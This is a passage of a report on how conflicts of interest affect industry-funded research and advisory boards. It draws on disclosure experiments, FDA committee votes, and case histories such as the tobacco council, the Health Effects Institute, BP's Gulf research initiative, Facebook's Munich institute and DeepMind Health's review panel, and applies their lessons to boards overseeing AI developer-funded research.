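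Industry-funded studies tend to favour the sponsor in nutrition research as well as in drug research. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses work by Lesser and colleagues on 206 publications about the health effects of milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. The odds of a favourable result were four to eight times as high when the drink's makers had paid for the study as when industry had paid nothing. The difference in percentages is smaller. If half of the independent papers were favourable, 80% to 89% of the makers' papers would be. Lesser and colleagues also looked separately at 35 intervention studies. Industry alone had paid for 16 of them, and none of the 16 was unfavourable, while seven of the other 19 were. If funding had made no difference, the chance of all seven falling in the second group would be less than 1%.

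The association is real, but it does not show that funding influenced anyone's judgment, because sponsors are not assigned to studies at random. Suppose that a company and a public agency each run 100 trials, and half of each set favour the drug. The agency publishes all of its trials. The company publishes its 50 favourable trials but only 25 of the other 50, so two thirds of its published trials are favourable. Suppose instead that the company publishes everything but tests only drugs that did well in small pilot studies, and two thirds of its trials are favourable. Anyone who counts published trials will find the same difference between company and agency in both cases.

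The two cases have very different implications for the design of a board. In the first, a board that knew of all 100 trials could publish the missing 25. In the second, there is nothing to correct, and a board that looked for suppressed papers would waste its time. A third possibility is that the company compares its drug with a weak rival, or with too low a dose of a strong one. The paper then reports its results honestly, but someone chose the question to get a favourable answer. Only a board that approves study plans in advance could object, and its members would need to know the field well enough to notice the problem. A centre cannot tell from evidence about outcomes alone which of these boards it needs.

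### When advisers disclose a conflict of interest

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a financial tie, but Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested it with jars of coins and found evidence against it. Disclosure is meant to let readers who know that a company pays a board member discount what the member says. Cain's dissertation of the same title gives the details.

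The 147 participants, all students at Carnegie Mellon University, served as either advisers or estimators in a task that involved guessing the value of six jars of money, worth $18.16 on average. An adviser examined each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and wrote down a suggested value. An estimator received the suggestion, saw the jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, and guessed. Estimators always earned more for accuracy, up to $5 for a guess within 50 cents. Some advisers were paid on the same terms. Others had a conflict of interest: they earned more the further the estimator's guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. Some estimators did not know about this conflict, while others saw it disclosed in large bold type under the suggestion. Advisers also recorded a private estimate, with a small reward for accuracy, so the experimenters could measure how far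 each one had exaggerated.

| Average per jar | No conflict | Hidden conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of the estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

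Disclosure raised the advisers' suggestions by $4. Once the estimators knew of the conflict, they moved only about $2.50 further from the advice, a change that was not statistically significant. Their errors grew and their earnings fell, although the fall in earnings was just short of significance (p = 0.052). Three rounds with feedback on the true values did not help them.

Estimators who saw the disclosure guessed $18.14 on average, which was almost exactly right, but their errors were larger because their guesses were more scattered. Some discounted the advice heavily and others hardly at all. Cain concedes another flaw, which is that people tended to undervalue the jars. Inflated advice was therefore often closer to the truth by accident, and an estimator who sensibly discounted it could end up further away.

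A second experiment, with 261 people, addressed these objections. Estimators judged the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh, which had sold for about $190,000 on average. They had proper information about each house and kept the same adviser throughout, and advisers had to write out the disclosure by hand. Advisers without a conflict suggested about $204,000, those with a hidden conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly and in the right direction, but Cain still reports effects on earnings similar to those in the coin study.

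Cain and his colleagues propose two reasons why advisers exaggerate more after disclosure. Advisers may expect the listener to discount the advice and inflate it to compensate. They may also feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) studied both mechanisms in further experiments in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*. Real listeners correct too little for exaggeration, unlike those in Crawford and Sobel's model, who correct for it exactly. In another experiment that Cain describes, 112 students answered questions such as the population of the United States after seeing a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some read a warning that the figure came from someone trying to push their answer up or down, but the warnings made no significant difference.

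Later work has narrowed the finding without overturning it. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran the coin-jar experiment with advisers who had a reputation to protect. They concluded that compulsory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients. In *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, Cain and Banker (2020) acknowledge that laboratory experiments have produced conflicting results, and that some researchers expect feedback, sanctions and professional norms to limit the damage. They reply that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose, whereas most biased experts believe what they say, which leaves listeners no lie to detect.

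A professor on an advisory board has a reputation to protect, unlike an anonymous student with $5.50 at stake. But the public cannot switch to a rival board as a client can switch advisers, so boards lack the competition that might make disclosure unnecessary. Most readers also cannot work out how much to discount a safety report when one of its five signatories consults for the developer.

Disclosure is still worthwhile, because it also lets whoever appoints the board decide who should sit on it and who should stay out of a particular discussion. Recusal does not depend on readers correctly adjusting for a conflict of interest, because the conflicted member gives no advice. In a small field, though, recusal may remove several members from a discussion at once.

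### Financial ties and votes on drug committees

Researchers could not find out whether advisers' financial ties matter without disclosure. The FDA's advisory committees vote in public on whether drugs are safe and effective, and the agency publishes many of their members' financial interests. A 2006 article in JAMA reported a "small" relationship between some kinds of tie and members' votes, as one of its authors recalled in testimony for CSPI (2024), a US consumer group. A study the FDA commissioned in 2009 found no statistically significant relationship.

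Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (2014) used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She separated members whose only tie was to the company behind the drug from members who also had ties to its competitors. To convert her odds ratios into probabilities, this report assumes that a member with no ties had a 60% chance of voting in the company's favour, which is an invented figure.

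| Member's ties | Odds ratio | Implied chance of a favourable vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 60% |
| Sponsor and competitors | 1.16 (not significant) | 64% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 69% |
| Seat on the sponsor's own advisory board only | 4.97 | 88% |

The last row concerns boards of the kind this report examines. Scientists who sat on an advisory board for the drug's maker, and for no competitor, were much more likely than untied members to side with that maker when they later voted on a government committee. Serving on the company's board may have changed their minds, through money, loyalty or months of hearing its case, or the company may have invited people who already believed in its products. Pham-Kanter's data cannot distinguish between these explanations. The distinction matters less than it seems for someone designing a board, because a funder that picks its own advisers will make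 the same sort of choice.

Ties to several companies do less harm, perhaps because a member who also consults for a rival may gain from the drug's failure, and one with many clients depends less on each. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees?* (Milbank Memorial Fund, 2014) found that the effect reversed for honoraria, with members who received them from both the sponsor and its competitors having lower odds of voting for the sponsor than members with no ties. But these votes were on one company's product, and multiple ties are safer only when the companies' interests conflict. If an AI safety board had to judge a testing rule that would burden every developer, a member with grants from four developers would have a reason to oppose it for each grant.

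*Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds* (Gaffney, 2015) reported on research that reached the opposite conclusion, at least for the committees' final decisions. Both claims can be true. At the median meeting, about 13% of the people present had a conflict, which is one or two people on a committee of 12. If each of them leans towards the sponsor by nine percentage points, the sponsor gains one extra vote in about seven decisions, and most decisions are not close enough for one vote to change the result. One vote matters more on a five-member advisory board, where it is a fifth of the total, and if the funder chose all five members, their leanings do not average out.

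Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, studied patient and consumer representatives on FDA drug committees. These members seldom take company money themselves, but many help run charities that do. At 38% of the 234 voting meetings between 2013 and 2022, at least one representative was active in an organisation with pharmaceutical donors, and at 11% the donors included the maker of the drug under review. The true shares are probably higher because donor lists are incomplete. Representatives often did not disclose these affiliations at the meeting. They could have declared them on the FDA's form, in a section headed "Other Involvements" that takes up about 2% of the document. Kanter and Mankowitz did not test whether the ties affected votes.

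The FDA can allow a member with an indirect tie of this kind to take part, and it has never published those permissions. In *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also asked for more openness about how the FDA decides such cases. A university centre's rules could have the same gap. A form that asks about consulting fees will not reveal that a member's laboratory depends on a foundation whose money comes from the developer.

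### Directors appointed after the chief executive

Besides being influenced by money, a director may also feel loyal to the person who brought him onto the board. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) tested this on company boards by measuring the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office, which they call co-option.

As co-option rose, boards monitored chief executives less closely. Chief executives became less likely to lose their jobs over poor results. Their pay rose, but its link to performance did not strengthen to match, and their companies invested more. None of these changes proves that a board is lax, since a growing company may have good reasons to invest and to pay well, but together they suggest that the board has stopped challenging the chief executive.

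Their second measure, which is more useful for assessing an advisory board, counts only the independent directors who joined before the present chief executive took office. The conventional measure counts all directors with no business or family link to the firm. If eight of ten directors have no such link, but six of those eight joined under the present chief executive, the board is 80% independent by the conventional measure and 20% by the stricter one. The stricter measure explained differences in monitoring better, and Coles and colleagues conclude that not all independent directors monitor effectively.

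The comparison is hard to interpret because co-option grows with a chief executive's time in office. People who last a long time may have proved themselves, so a board has less reason to dismiss them after one bad year, and any estimate has to separate that from loyalty. A friendly board can also have advantages, as in the theory of friendly boards. *The bright side of co‐opted boards* links such boards to more innovation, because managers who fear less for their jobs take more risks. Shareholders may want that, but it is a poor argument for having friendly members on a body whose job is to slow down a risky launch.

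The measure can be applied to advisory boards with little change. Anyone can find out when each member joined and who ran the centre, or the company's grant programme, at the time. A centre whose director has served for eight years may have outside members who have no financial ties but all owe their seats to that director. They might defend the director very well against the funder, but they would be less likely to notice that the director had quietly given the funder what it wanted.

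### What a test of advisory boards would need

None of these researchers ran an experiment that gave some research centres a board and compared them with centres without one. Comparing existing centres is a poor substitute. A university may set up a board after a scandal, or because a new funder looks risky, so centres with boards could show more interference than centres without them even if every board helped. Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach made the same point about company boards. Boards may also make researchers more willing to report pressure, which would make a good board appear to cause more of it.

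Random assignment would deal with the first problem, but the trial would have to be large. If 18% of projects face pressure from a funder, as McCrabb and colleagues found, and a good board would halve that rate, a researcher would need about 220 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. In practice the number would be higher, because projects in the same centre share a board and a funder. McCrabb and colleagues searched ten years of trials from around the world and got 98 usable answers.

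A large public funder could run something close to a randomised trial of advisory boards. If it planned to require boards at all of its centres over several years, it could draw lots for the order and compare the early centres with those still waiting. It could also give half of the boards a right to publish and the other half only a right to advise. McCrabb and colleagues recommend a more modest step, a public register of government-funded studies and the terms of their funding, which would at least let outsiders compare centres with different contracts.

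A trial of advisory boards could measure the time from a finished draft to publication, the share of completed projects that are published, and the number of changes to a paper's conclusions after the funder has read it. These would be better measures than the number of complaints, because boards may encourage people to complain. A centre can record all three from the day it signs a grant, whether or not it has a board.

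## Case histories of boards at industry-funded research centres

Without such a trial, the best evidence comes from industry-funded programmes whose contracts or internal papers have become public. In each of the four cases below, the funder paid for research into harm that its own products or operations might cause, but the rules differed widely.

### The tobacco industry's scientific board

In 1954 the big American cigarette companies, alarmed by studies linking smoking to lung cancer, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later renamed the Council for Tobacco Research, to fund research on smoking and health. A Scientific Advisory Board of qualified scientists judged its grant applications. The companies supplied the money and had the final say on who joined the board.

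Much of what the public knows about the council comes from a fraud case that the US government brought in 1999. Judge Gladys Kessler ruled that the companies had broken the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written mainly to fight organised crime. *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (Kessler, 2006) covers how the board's members were selected and approved in its account of the "enterprise", the legal term for the group through which the companies acted together. The same part of the opinion covers the council's newsletters and press releases, which could promote the council by citing its board of respected scientists.

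The board controlled only one of the routes by which the council funded scientists. The council also paid for "special projects" that bypassed the board. Kessler discussed these under research directed by the companies' executives and lawyers, alongside witness preparation and the lawyers' "special accounts". Lawyers who choose studies have to consider how the research will sound in court. A board member could judge every application he saw honestly and still have no influence over that work. Readers who noticed the council's name on a paper might nevertheless assume that the board had approved it.

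Even the honest research may have served the companies. In a 1972 memorandum, Fred Panzer, a public relations specialist at the Tobacco Institute, the industry's trade association, wrote that for nearly twenty years the industry had followed a "holding strategy". It included creating doubt about the charge that smoking harms health without denying it, and encouraging objective scientific research. SourceWatch, a wiki, quotes the memorandum from Kessler's findings. A good study usually raises new questions, so a company that pays for good studies can say for decades that more research is needed. A board that judges one application at a time has no opportunity to object to this strategy.

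Kessler also found that the companies "suppressed, concealed, and terminated scientific research", as quoted in Blackstone Today's *DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009). That finding covers about fifty years and different companies at different times, so it does not establish that anyone suppressed a study the board had approved. According to Tobacco Control Laws' *United States v. Philip Morris USA*, an appeal court upheld the ruling against the companies but not against the council or the Tobacco Institute, which had both been disbanded.

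The way the tobacco board's members were appointed was weak by this report's criteria, but the special projects would have bypassed the board even if a university senate had chosen every member. A board needs authority over everything that carries the unit's name, or at least a full list of it. A university centre funded by an AI developer could adopt a rule against accepting money for any project its board has not seen, and keep a public register naming who approved each project.

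### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), in Boston, studies how air pollution affects people's health. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and motor vehicle makers founded it in 1980 and have shared the cost of its core programme. The two funders usually want different things from the research, because the EPA needs evidence to defend the pollution limits it sets and the vehicle makers have to pay to comply with them.

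HEI also divides the work between two committees. One commissions and supervises studies. The other has no part in that and reviews the finished reports, and HEI publishes its commentary with the researchers' text. This separation is a sensible precaution, because people who picked a study and followed it for three years have some reason to think well of it. The arrangement resembles the dual boards that Adams and Ferreira modelled, except that HEI's committees deal with researchers who want to publish rather than a manager who may prefer to withhold information.

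HEI faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. The Harvard Six Cities study had followed about 8,000 adults and found that death rates, adjusted for smoking and other risks, were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study using American Cancer Society data also linked air pollution to higher death rates. When the EPA relied on both studies to propose limits on fine particles, industry groups and members of Congress demanded the raw data. Harvard had promised its participants confidentiality, so instead of releasing the data, it asked HEI to organise an independent reanalysis.

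HEI chose a team led by Daniel Krewski, a Canadian statistician who had not worked on either study. The team checked the data against the original records, closely reproduced the main results and then tried many other statistical models. The central finding held, though the link with mortality seemed stronger among people with less education, and sulphur dioxide also appeared to be associated with deaths. HEI published the team's report in 2000, although it was bad news for companies that had hoped the finding would be overturned.

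This is better evidence of independence than a long record without quarrels. Both sides accepted HEI as the referee knowing that the reanalysis would disappoint one of them. When two funders with opposite hopes balance each other, the unit has some freedom. If one threatens to leave over a result, the other has a reason to defend the unit, and the threat looks like an admission that the first wanted a different result.

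The Health Effects Institute (HEI) still has government and industry sponsors and a research plan that runs to 2030, according to its *New Report on Air Quality Trends Associated with Unconventional Oil & Gas*. Its government sponsor, the EPA, has become less dependable. The EPA has lost thousands of staff and closed its independent research office, according to *House FY27 EPA Funding Bill Would Cut Public Health Protections* (2026), by the Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group. In May 2026 a House subcommittee voted 7–5 for a bill that would cut the agency's budget further. A cut to the EPA's total budget may not reach HEI. But if two funders each pay $5 million and one halves its contribution, the other's share rises from 50% to 67%, even though nobody decided to raise it.

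The balance between HEI's funders can also fail while both keep paying. Under an administration that wants fewer limits on pollution, the EPA and the vehicle makers may hope for the same answer, and neither would then offset the other's influence.

### BP and the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative

In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, at a well owned by the oil company BP, killed 11 people. Engineers took 87 days to cap the well. In May, while oil was still flowing, BP pledged $500 million over ten years for independent research on the effects of oil spills, starting with this one. The programme became the Gulf of Mexico Research Initiative (GoMRI).

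BP had a large financial stake in the science because US law sets penalties for a spill partly by the barrel. According to *From Disaster to Understanding* (2021), a history co-written by the chair of GoMRI's board, the legal process held BP responsible for 3.19 million barrels, while the scientific consensus was closer to 5 million.

The programme was based on a contract between BP and the Gulf of Mexico Alliance, a non-profit whose members are the governors of the five Gulf states. GoMRI (2015) published an annotated version that sets out in unusual detail who could do what.

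| Matter | Who had the power |
|---|---|
| Appointing the 20 board members | BP for ten, the Alliance for ten |
| Removing a member | Whichever of the two had appointed that member, with or without cause |
| Choosing projects and renewing them each year | The board alone |
| Wording of each call for proposals | The board, with the approval of BP and the Alliance |
| Changing the research themes | The board, with BP's agreement |
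| Publishing results | The researchers, with narrow exceptions |
| Ending payments through the programme | BP, on listed grounds and after 90 days |

GoMRI's board governed the choice of projects, although GoMRI's website describes it as an independent advisory body. Its decisions on projects were "not subject to consultation with or approval by" BP or the Alliance. This mattered as much for yearly renewals as for first awards, because a researcher whose results embarrassed BP needed the board's approval, not BP's, to keep her grant.

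When the board could not reach consensus, a decision needed the votes of two thirds of the members in office, or 14 of 20. BP's ten appointees therefore needed four of the Alliance's to pass anything, where a simple majority would have required only one. The rule also made obstruction easier, because any seven members could block a grant, and BP could have replaced all ten of its appointees in a day.

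BP might have gained from a deadlock on the board. If the board failed to agree on how to distribute a year's money, that money dropped out of the year's budget. BP could then, in consultation with the board, either return it in a later year or create "an alternative management process" to spend it on the programme's goals. Such a process could have become BP's version of the tobacco council's special projects. The contract states that BP "shall" do one or the other when a research team has underspent, but only that it "may" after a deadlock, which suggests that BP would also have been free to do neither.

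Leaving its seats empty would have weakened BP's position, though, because the threshold depended on the number of members in office. If BP had dismissed its ten appointees and named no successors, the board would have consisted of ten Alliance members, any seven of whom could have decided everything. One phrase in a contract can therefore address the problem of an appointing authority that leaves a board short of members.

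The rules on publication avoid the vagueness that Kasenda and colleagues found in drug trial protocols. Researchers did not need BP's approval to publish. If they had requested and used BP's confidential information, they had to send BP the draft 60 days before publication, and BP could have that information removed. If BP did not reply in time, the contract treated the draft as accepted. BP could also ask for a delay of up to 60 days while a university filed for a patent. Each lead university had to certify that its researchers had developed the project without a request or suggestion from BP, a condition that most special projects would have failed.

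BP kept more influence than these clauses suggest. It had a veto over the wording of every call, so it could in principle have excluded an awkward question. It was also entitled to detailed briefings of up to two days on the board's deliberations. A member whom BP could dismiss without giving a reason might have had those briefings in mind while speaking. The contract also provided that the Alliance's involvement would not trigger state laws on open meetings and public records, so a journalist could not use those laws to find out what had been said.

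In practice, BP seems to have handed over even the appointments it controlled. Its chief scientist, Ellen Williams, asked Rita Colwell, a former director of the US National Science Foundation, to lead the board. GoMRI's *Research Board* reports that Colwell then picked the scientists and that BP neither suggested nor rejected anyone. The governors each nominated two members. Over ten years the programme made more than 100 grants, the largest of about $21 million. It awarded over $410 million for research, including money that BP had distributed before the board was ready.

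The evidence that BP behaved well comes mainly from the board's own members and staff. Even if their account is complete, it is hard to tell whether the rules deterred BP or BP never wanted to interfere. If it never wanted to, weaker rules would have produced the same record. A documented dispute over a damaging paper would be more informative, as the reanalysis was at HEI.

### Facebook's gift to Munich

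In January 2019 Facebook announced $7.5 million (€6.5 million) for a new Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich. The institute opened that October. AIwire's *TUM Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence Officially Opened* (2019) described the donation as free of conditions. Facebook (2019) said the institute's director, Christoph Lütge, a professor of business ethics at the university, would work with an advisory board drawn from academia, civil society and industry to identify research questions.

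The university's agreement with Facebook stayed confidential, but the gift letter became public. According to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia, the letter let Facebook stop paying at any time after the first $1.5 million without giving a reason, and required that Lütge head the institute. This is a second-hand account of a legal document. If both points are right, the gift came with conditions on the money but none on the research, and Facebook had firmly committed a fifth of the sum it announced.

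German politicians and journalists saw the exit clause as a way to suppress unwelcome results. Lütge answered the criticism in Times Higher Education's *Facebook-funded AI ethics institute faces independence questions*. He said the institute had it in writing that it was "entirely free" to spend the money on any research it liked, and that he would not have accepted otherwise. The advisory board would have no Facebook employees, and the institute was looking for other backers. The money would pay for doctoral and postdoctoral researchers on temporary contracts rather than new permanent professorships, so the institute would be under less pressure to win repeat funding and have less reason to avoid antagonising Facebook.

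The last argument is partly right. Temporary posts do make it easier for a university to say no to a company, because a university that has hired permanent professors with the company's money must find their salaries elsewhere if the company leaves. But saying no is no easier for the people who hold those posts, since a doctoral student two years from finishing has more to lose from a cancelled grant than a tenured professor. She also does much of the research and can see which topics might cause trouble.

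Keeping Facebook's employees off the board was worthwhile, but the larger danger was the board's lack of control over the remaining $6 million. Members with no tie to Facebook could advise freely on research questions without having any say over that money. Naming the director in the gift created a related problem. The university cannot replace a director named in a gift without reopening the terms, and everyone at the institute knows whom the funder wanted. These problems remain even if Lütge, whom the university had employed since 2010, was the best choice, as he may well have been.

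Virginia Dignum, an AI ethics researcher then at Delft University of Technology who had worked with Lütge, warned in the same article that universities should also beware of "ethics washing", the use of ethics research to improve a company's image without changing its conduct. As with the tobacco board's honest grants, a company may get what it wants from sound research without interfering in it. Rules on appointment and publication do not prevent this, though a board could refuse to let the funder use the centre's name in its publicity.

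### Other explanations for the successes

HEI and GoMRI look better than the other two, but their boards may not be the reason. The four also differed in how many funders they had, how firmly those funders had committed the money, and how closely the public was watching.

The number of funders explains little by itself. Several cigarette companies funded the tobacco council, but this didn't help because they all wanted the same answer. GoMRI had one large funder and seems to have worked. HEI benefited from disagreement among its funders. Splitting the power to appoint board members can produce some of that disagreement without a second funder, as it did at GoMRI, where states damaged by the spill appointed half of the board. Even so, the states' interests were not fully opposed to BP's. The Gulf states depend partly on oil, fishing and tourism, so their governors may have welcomed findings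 of clean water as much as BP did.

A university centre can split the power to appoint its board much more easily than it can find a second funder. An AI developer could name two members of a five-person board, a consumer group or scientific academy could name two more, and those four could choose the chair. The developer would still have sympathetic advisers, who can tell it the most in Crawford and Sobel's model, but it should be able to remove them only for cause.

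Funding committed in advance is arguably a stronger safeguard. If the hypothetical centre's grant had had three years left, the developer could not have punished the unfavourable paper by declining to renew it. This protection weakens as the end date approaches, as it does for board members on renewable terms. GoMRI avoided part of this problem because it had a fixed end date and no prospect of renewal, though its researchers may have wanted oil industry funding from other sources afterwards.

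BP's promise of funding was also less secure than full payment upfront, because BP paid for research one quarter at a time. At $50 million a year, it had usually handed over no more than about $12.5 million in advance. BP could leave if projects strayed from the call for proposals and the problem was not resolved "to BP's satisfaction" within 90 days. To use that clause, it would probably have had to contradict the board, which certified each year that every project was within the call. Leaving might not have saved BP money either, because the contract also described how BP might distribute the rest of the $500 million by another process. Only the Alliance, and not the researchers, could enforce these terms, and it had to do so through confidential arbitration in Houston.

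The same spill also led to the Gulf Research Program at the US National Academies. The companies involved paid the programme $500 million in penalties, to be held in an independent endowment and spent over 30 years, according to Newswise's *GCOOS-RA Members Appointed to Board Implementing Gulf Research Plan*. An advisory board oversees the programme's work, but it does not need the power to defend the budget because the companies cannot threaten it, whatever the researchers find. However, the legal settlements fixed the programme's three broad activities as research, education and monitoring.

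Few funders will provide an endowment unless a court is involved. An endowment that spends 4% a year would need £100 million to replace the £4 million a year that the developer gave the hypothetical centre. Paying five years' funding upfront into an account that the developer cannot access would require £20 million. That is still a lot to ask, but it would protect the centre far better than Munich's terms, which allowed the sponsor to stop funding after the first payment.

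Tobacco drew at least as much public scrutiny as the Gulf oil spill. This did not stop the special projects, because the relevant papers stayed in company files until lawsuits forced their release. In Munich, scrutiny made the gift letter public, but only after the university had accepted it. Scrutiny seems to help most when outsiders can read the terms and follow individual decisions. GoMRI published its contract and required researchers to deposit their data in a public database, so anyone who suspected that a paper favoured BP could check the measurements. This was a real safeguard, even though the board's meetings were closed.

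BP agreed to such terms because in May 2010 it needed credible research more than control, and a company in that position may be unlikely to interfere whatever the rules are. An AI developer that has had no disaster has less reason to give up as much, so BP's example may not apply to it. But the pressure on BP eased long before the programme ended, and by then BP could not change the contract without the Alliance's signature.

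## Case histories of outside reviewers who depended on a company's data

A scientist funded by BP to study the Gulf could still collect her own water samples. Someone who wants to know what Facebook shows its users, or how an AI model behaved in its developer's internal tests, usually has to ask the company for the data. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (2026) draws the same contrast between social media and the drug, tobacco and food industries, where academics can often generate their own data.

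Good rules on appointment and removal do little for a reviewer who depends on a company's data. The company chooses what to measure, so it decides which records exist, and it also decides which of them to show and when. Managers have reasons to withhold information from people who monitor them, as the theory of friendly boards predicts, but a dataset may also be hard to prepare, or privacy law may forbid its release. A reviewer who cannot see the data has trouble telling these obstacles from excuses.

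### DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers

DeepMind, a London AI company that Google bought in 2014, set up a health business in February 2016. Its first product was Streams, an app that alerts doctors and nurses to patients who may have acute kidney injury. The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, had sent DeepMind identifiable records of 1.6 million patients for testing the app.

DeepMind announced its health business and a panel of nine outside reviewers at the same time. Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's founders, chose all nine, according to the first annual report of the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017). He had not known any of them before, and wrote that he wanted people who would "yell at us". They served one-year terms without pay and elected their own chair, Julian Huppert, a former member of Parliament.

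This board was weak on appointment and tenure, but its access was unusually good. Members signed a short pledge instead of a non-disclosure agreement and could speak to the press at any time. They ran their own secretariat, and their only duty was to publish an annual report. DeepMind gave them £50,000 a year, which they could spend on experts without its approval. They spent £59,315 in the first year, and DeepMind covered the difference when they asked.

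The panel used the money to check things its members could not judge themselves. It got quotations from three security companies and hired one, First Base Technologies, which spent two weeks examining the app, the servers, the data centre and how DeepMind wrote its software. First Base found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium, and the panel published its reports. In *A New model for oversight of technology companies?*, Huppert recalls asking Microsoft's health business whether it would allow a similar audit. It told him it did not need one because it knew its software was secure.

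The panel also commissioned a legal opinion on the patient records. Its lawyers saw the unredacted contracts and concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, handling data on another organisation's instructions. Any breach of data protection law was therefore the responsibility of the hospital, the Royal Free. In July 2017 the Information Commissioner, who enforces that law in the UK, agreed about DeepMind's role. She also ruled that the Royal Free had broken the law when it supplied the records.

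The panel interpreted the law correctly but missed the violation. It had no authority over the hospital, had not discussed the matter with it, and declined in its report to comment on the hospital's obligations. A reader who relied on that report alone would have learned that DeepMind had kept to its contracts, but not whether the hospital should have sent it the records. A board with full access to one organisation can easily overlook a fault in that organisation's dealings with another.

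Having access did not guarantee that the reviewers understood the company's work either. After a press briefing on the first report, Quartz wrote that they did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind used AI on health data. The subject was confusing because Streams used no AI, while some of the company's research projects did. But nine busy people who meet a few times a year will struggle to follow a technical business, even if it answers all their questions.

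In its second report (2018), the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money, a question the public cared about more than server security. After detailed conversations with the company, the panel still could not answer it. The panel suggested that DeepMind might hope to profit abroad, promote Google's other services, or simply do good, and noted that the company had not settled some of these questions. It also asked whether Alphabet, the parent of both Google and DeepMind, could order DeepMind Health to break its promises, and recommended finding ways to make those promises survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners.

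Five months later, in November 2018, *Scaling Streams with Google* (Hassabis, Suleyman and King, 2018) announced that the Streams team would join Google. The panel ended with the move. Silicon UK's *Google To Take Over Controversial NHS App* reported DeepMind's explanation that the panel focused too much on the UK and was "unlikely to be the right structure" for an international business. According to Huppert, neither of the groups that took over the work has used an equivalent panel.

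These events don't prove that the panel's criticism led to its closure, since Alphabet had ordinary commercial reasons to combine its health businesses. But because the panel was attached to one unit, Alphabet could end it by reorganising that unit, without dismissing anyone. The panel would have been safer if DeepMind had written its rights into contracts with hospitals, because the hospitals could then have required any successor to keep it.

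Huppert identifies a less obvious weakness. Members had a right to be told what was happening inside DeepMind Health, and they could tell the public everything because they had signed no confidentiality agreements. But Alphabet, which would decide their future, shared information only with people who had signed such agreements, so nobody could tell the members what was happening there.

DeepMind had also tightened the terms in the panel's last year. The reviewers had proposed staggered three-year terms but accepted an initial appointment of one year, with up to three years suggested. DeepMind's head of applied AI kept the final say on who joined. The reviewers also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice of anything they published outside the annual report. In return, each member could receive £6,157 a year. The payment was sensible, because unpaid members had found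 the workload unsustainable. The one-year appointments were harder to defend, because reviewers who wanted to stay now risked losing a fee as well as a seat.

### Social Science One and the missing data

Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford founded Social Science One in 2018 to give academics access to Facebook's data on elections and democracy. To protect confidentiality, they planned a commission of senior academics who would have full access to the company's information but give up the right to publish from it. The commission would identify useful datasets, and other researchers would apply to study them and publish without needing Facebook's approval. Seven politically diverse foundations, including the Omidyar Network and the Charles Koch Foundation, funded the research, so the researchers did not depend on Facebook for their grants.

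Scholars studying social media's effect on democracy depended on Facebook for data. When the first grants went out in April 2019, Facebook's *First Grants Announced for Independent Research on Social Media’s Impact on Democracy* (2019) described a data-sharing system that the company was still building. By late August, the 83 scholars who had won funding had only part of the data they had been led to expect, according to the Social Science Research Council (2019), the American non-profit that administered the grants. Some could not complete their projects, and neither Facebook nor the privacy advisers could say when the rest of the data would arrive. The foundations funding the research set a deadline of 30 September and recommended winding down the whole programme if Facebook missed it.

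The foundations' threat to withdraw their funding was weak, though they may have had no better one. The money went to academics, so withdrawing it would have hurt the people waiting for the data and cost Facebook nothing. In a joint reply, Social Science One and Facebook thanked the foundations for their "initial support" over a planned one-year term and promised to continue without them.

In December 2019, the project's co-chairs and European advisers publicly complained that Facebook had "still not provided academics with anything approaching adequate data access" (Social Science One, 2019, *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee*, Social Science Research Council). Even credible researchers, they added, had to trust that the platforms had supplied complete and accurate data, a problem that more data would not have solved. The advisers wanted independent auditors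 to verify the data, and asked companies and public authorities to act within the first half of 2020.

Facebook released a large dataset early that year. More than 60 academics would be able to study the websites that users had linked to between January 2017 and February 2019, according to PYMNTS's *Unprecedented Facebook Data-Sharing Plan Takes Off After Privacy Delays*. It is unclear whether the complaint sped up the release. Facebook had a serious reason for delay and may have been working as fast as it could, because the release needed new legal agreements and new uses of differential privacy, a technique that adds random noise to figures so that nobody can pick out an individual. But a researcher with a two-year grant loses the same months whether the delay comes from technical problems or from reluctance to share data, and King and Persily's commission had no power to set a release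 date.

### The 2020 election study

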